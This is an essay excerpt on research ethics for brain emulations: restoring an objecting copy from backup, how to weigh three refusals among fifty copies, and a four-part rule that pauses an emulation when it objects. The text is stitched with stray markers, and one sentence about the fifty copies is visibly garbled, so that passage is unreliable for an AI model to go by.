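Restoring an emulation can't erase its refusal, whether or not the restored emulation is the same person. If it is the same person, it has refused and forgotten, like a woman with dementia who objects every Tuesday and remembers none of it. If it is a different person, it hasn't refused anything, but the researchers have got rid of the one who did. So they can't claim both that nobody died and that the restored emulation never refused.

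A defender of restoration could borrow an argument about criminal responsibility. Suppose Shriya had committed a crime in July before being restored from her March backup. The new Shriya could point out that if someone had installed the backup in a second body in March, she would not be responsible for what the first Shriya did in July. Her case differs only in that the installation came later. By the same reasoning, the defender could say, a refusal in July isn't hers either, and she is free to agree to the study again.

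Even so, the researchers would owe the restored emulation the truth. They could play it the recording in which it says "You've had me doing this for years" and ask whether it still wants to take part. Its agreement would then be better informed than it was the first time. But they could do this while keeping the edited version on file, so the argument is not a reason to delete it.

The earlier version might also be useful as an adviser to the researchers, much as a consultee is in England. It probably knows better than a relative would what the edited emulation would have wanted, but it might care more about the success of the study than about a successor it has never met.

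The case for restoring an emulation from a backup is strongest if the emulation asked for this in advance. Sandberg discusses a similar arrangement in Live Science, in which an emulation volunteers for very painful or even lethal experiments on the understanding that a backup will replace the copy that suffers. He leaves open whether this could be moral, and notes that current views on self-experimentation rule it out. Even if the volunteer expects to wake up unharmed, the copy in pain may have nothing to look forward to. If that copy begs the researchers not to delete it, an agreement made before the pain began is a weak reason to go ahead.

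The researchers also can't make it up to the deleted emulation by treating its replacement well. If the two are different people, Bradley and Saad's point about compensation applies: a thief doesn't make up for a theft by giving a generous present to a stranger.

Routinely restoring an emulation that objects to an earlier save would also discourage refusals. An emulation that knew it would lose its last two weeks whenever it said no would have a good reason to keep quiet, and researchers could learn little from its silence. Chomanski quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who count going back to a save point among the "godlike powers" of anyone who runs a simulated world, and who think such a person would also have "the obligations of a god". A more modest obligation would be to keep the file of any emulation that has objected, so that researchers could undo a mistake about identity.

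### Fifty copies, three refusals

Suppose the researchers make 50 copies of the emulation, give each the same edit, and start them on the word lists. After two weeks, three refuse to go on and 47 continue without complaint.

If three of an emulation's 50 copies object to continuing in a study, those three may leave. The other 47 can't outvote them or consent for them. All 50 remember agreeing to the study, but they have been separate participants since they were copied, and each goes through its own study sessions.

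Having duplicates doesn't make a copy's distress matter less either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that in an infinite universe, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anybody does. He says it would be absurd to conclude that causing someone here to suffer therefore doesn't matter.

The three refusals may also be evidence about the other 47 copies. If three people out of 50 refuse a blood test, the most likely explanation is that people differ and these three hate needles. But the copies all started with the same mind and the same edit, so something later must have made them act differently, perhaps the order of their lists, a tester's manner or random noise in the simulation. The three might have experienced something unpleasant that the others did not, or all 50 might be heading toward refusal and these three were the first.

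A more worrying possibility is that all 50 mind and the edit has left most of them unable to show it. Suppose the researchers consider two explanations:

- The edit is harmless, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of refusing for some incidental reason.
- The edit makes every copy miserable but also makes refusing so hard that each has only a 6 percent chance of managing it.

The researchers give the second explanation a 10 percent chance. If the copies' refusals are independent, exactly three would refuse about 1.2 percent of the time under the first explanation and about 23 percent of the time under the second. After three refusals, the researchers should therefore raise the chance of the second explanation to about 68 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how a few refusals can be a reason to worry about the copies that say nothing.

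The three objections are a reason to pause the other 47 copies and find out the cause, but not to withdraw them. A copy that enjoyed the study could fairly complain if it had to leave only because three others didn't. If the three had the same rude tester, the others can go back to their lists. If the three had done more sessions, the researchers should stop the others before they reach the same number.

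The researchers shouldn't delete the three that refused and replace them with three new copies of a willing one. They would again have 50 participants and no refusals, and anyone who saw only the final group would think the edit was harmless.

### A candidate rule

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework*, from a group that promotes brain emulation, has oversight among its themes, but its summary contains no rule on objection. The following rule extends the human ones:

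1. Any apparent objection stops the experiment and, by default, pauses the emulation.
2. Someone independent of the experiment looks for the cause.
3. Resuming the experiment requires more than a finding that the emulation is incompetent.
4. No edit may target the signs of objection.

Parts of the candidate rule resemble published proposals. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes that if test equipment finds a serious problem with a *mindclone*, a software copy of a person's mind, researchers should promptly put it into "sleep-mode" so that it doesn't suffer. The candidate rule would also let the emulation trigger the pause by saying no.

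*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) draws on Talmudic law to base protections for AI systems on their observable behavior while their consciousness remains uncertain. It treats suffering behavior as a particularly reliable sign of consciousness. That is doubtful for an emulation, which would protest whether or not it was conscious, but pausing is such a minor burden that its trigger doesn't have to be reliable. The framework gives the participant no veto, because it allows potentially harmful research that is sufficiently necessary and valuable.

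The second part exists because the experimenter has too much power and too much to gain. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar complete control over a child's brain. Nobody would need to watch Balthasar if everyone in his world always acted justly, and watching him wouldn't help if everyone were cruel, because the watchers would be cruel too. Most laboratories fall between these extremes, so an independent reviewer could do some good.

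The reviewer can examine a paused emulation's saved state without running it. She should look only for the cause of the objection, since Bradley and Saad count constant monitoring of Emma's thoughts as a wrong in itself. Running another copy to test an explanation could distress that copy too.

Under the third part, the reviewer might let the lists resume if the emulation had objected to a noise, she had removed it, and the emulation no longer minded. She could not let them resume merely because the emulation failed a capacity test. If it kept refusing, it would leave the study, and the researchers would have to let it keep running elsewhere unless it preferred something else. They would also need a deadline, perhaps a week, because otherwise they could comply by pausing every emulation that refused and never restarting it.

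### Objections to the rule

**False alarms.** Suppose the software mistakes a groan or a joke for an objection once in every ten hours of the emulation's experience. An emulation running at human speed would set off less than one false alarm in an eight-hour working day, but at 100 times that speed it would set off 80. If each took 15 minutes to review, a day's alarms would take the reviewer 20 hours, and she would soon start approving restarts without checking them.

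The researchers could run the emulation more slowly, which would take longer but keep the reviews genuine. They could also agree with the emulation on clear signals before the edit, but it might forget them, so plain refusals would have to count too. They must not make the emulation less expressive to reduce the number of alarms.

An emulation may object to the pause itself, saying, "Stop the lists, but don't switch me off." It may think that a pause is death, or not trust the researchers to restart it. Pausing it would then override one objection to honor another.

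This objection seems right, and it is why the rule pauses the emulation only by default. If the emulation has refused pauses, the researchers can stop the lists, keep it running somewhere quiet, and slow it to human speed so that the reviewer can keep up. The software would have to do this automatically too. The decision is harder if the emulation is in agony. A short pause might be justified as a step to prevent pain, much as a nurse in England may hold an arm still to take a needle out. But the emulation might still prefer the pain to the risk of never waking up, and if it understood that risk, it is hard to see why the researchers' preference should prevail.

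**Repairing a painful defect.** Suppose a flawed scan has left an emulation in constant burning pain, and researchers want to test an edit that might cure it. The fourth part of the rule shouldn't forbid this edit, even though a successful one would also stop the screaming, because the edit targets the pain that causes the screaming. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

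The reviewer may find it hard to tell whether an edit has cured the emulation's pain or only silenced its complaint, since the same circuit could carry both. If the reviewer can't tell, the researchers should not call the edit a cure.

The emulation might also resist the repair. Doctors who override a human patient's refusal can often argue that waiting would make the patient worse. A paused emulation doesn't get worse, so the researchers can wait for a gentler method or for better evidence that this one works. This removes much of the reason to force the repair now, but only if the wait will eventually end. Live Science reports that it is uncertain whether scientists may store damaged emulations while they try to make a better version. If no better method emerged, the researchers would have to choose between repairing the emulation against its will, running it in pain and leaving it switched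 off.
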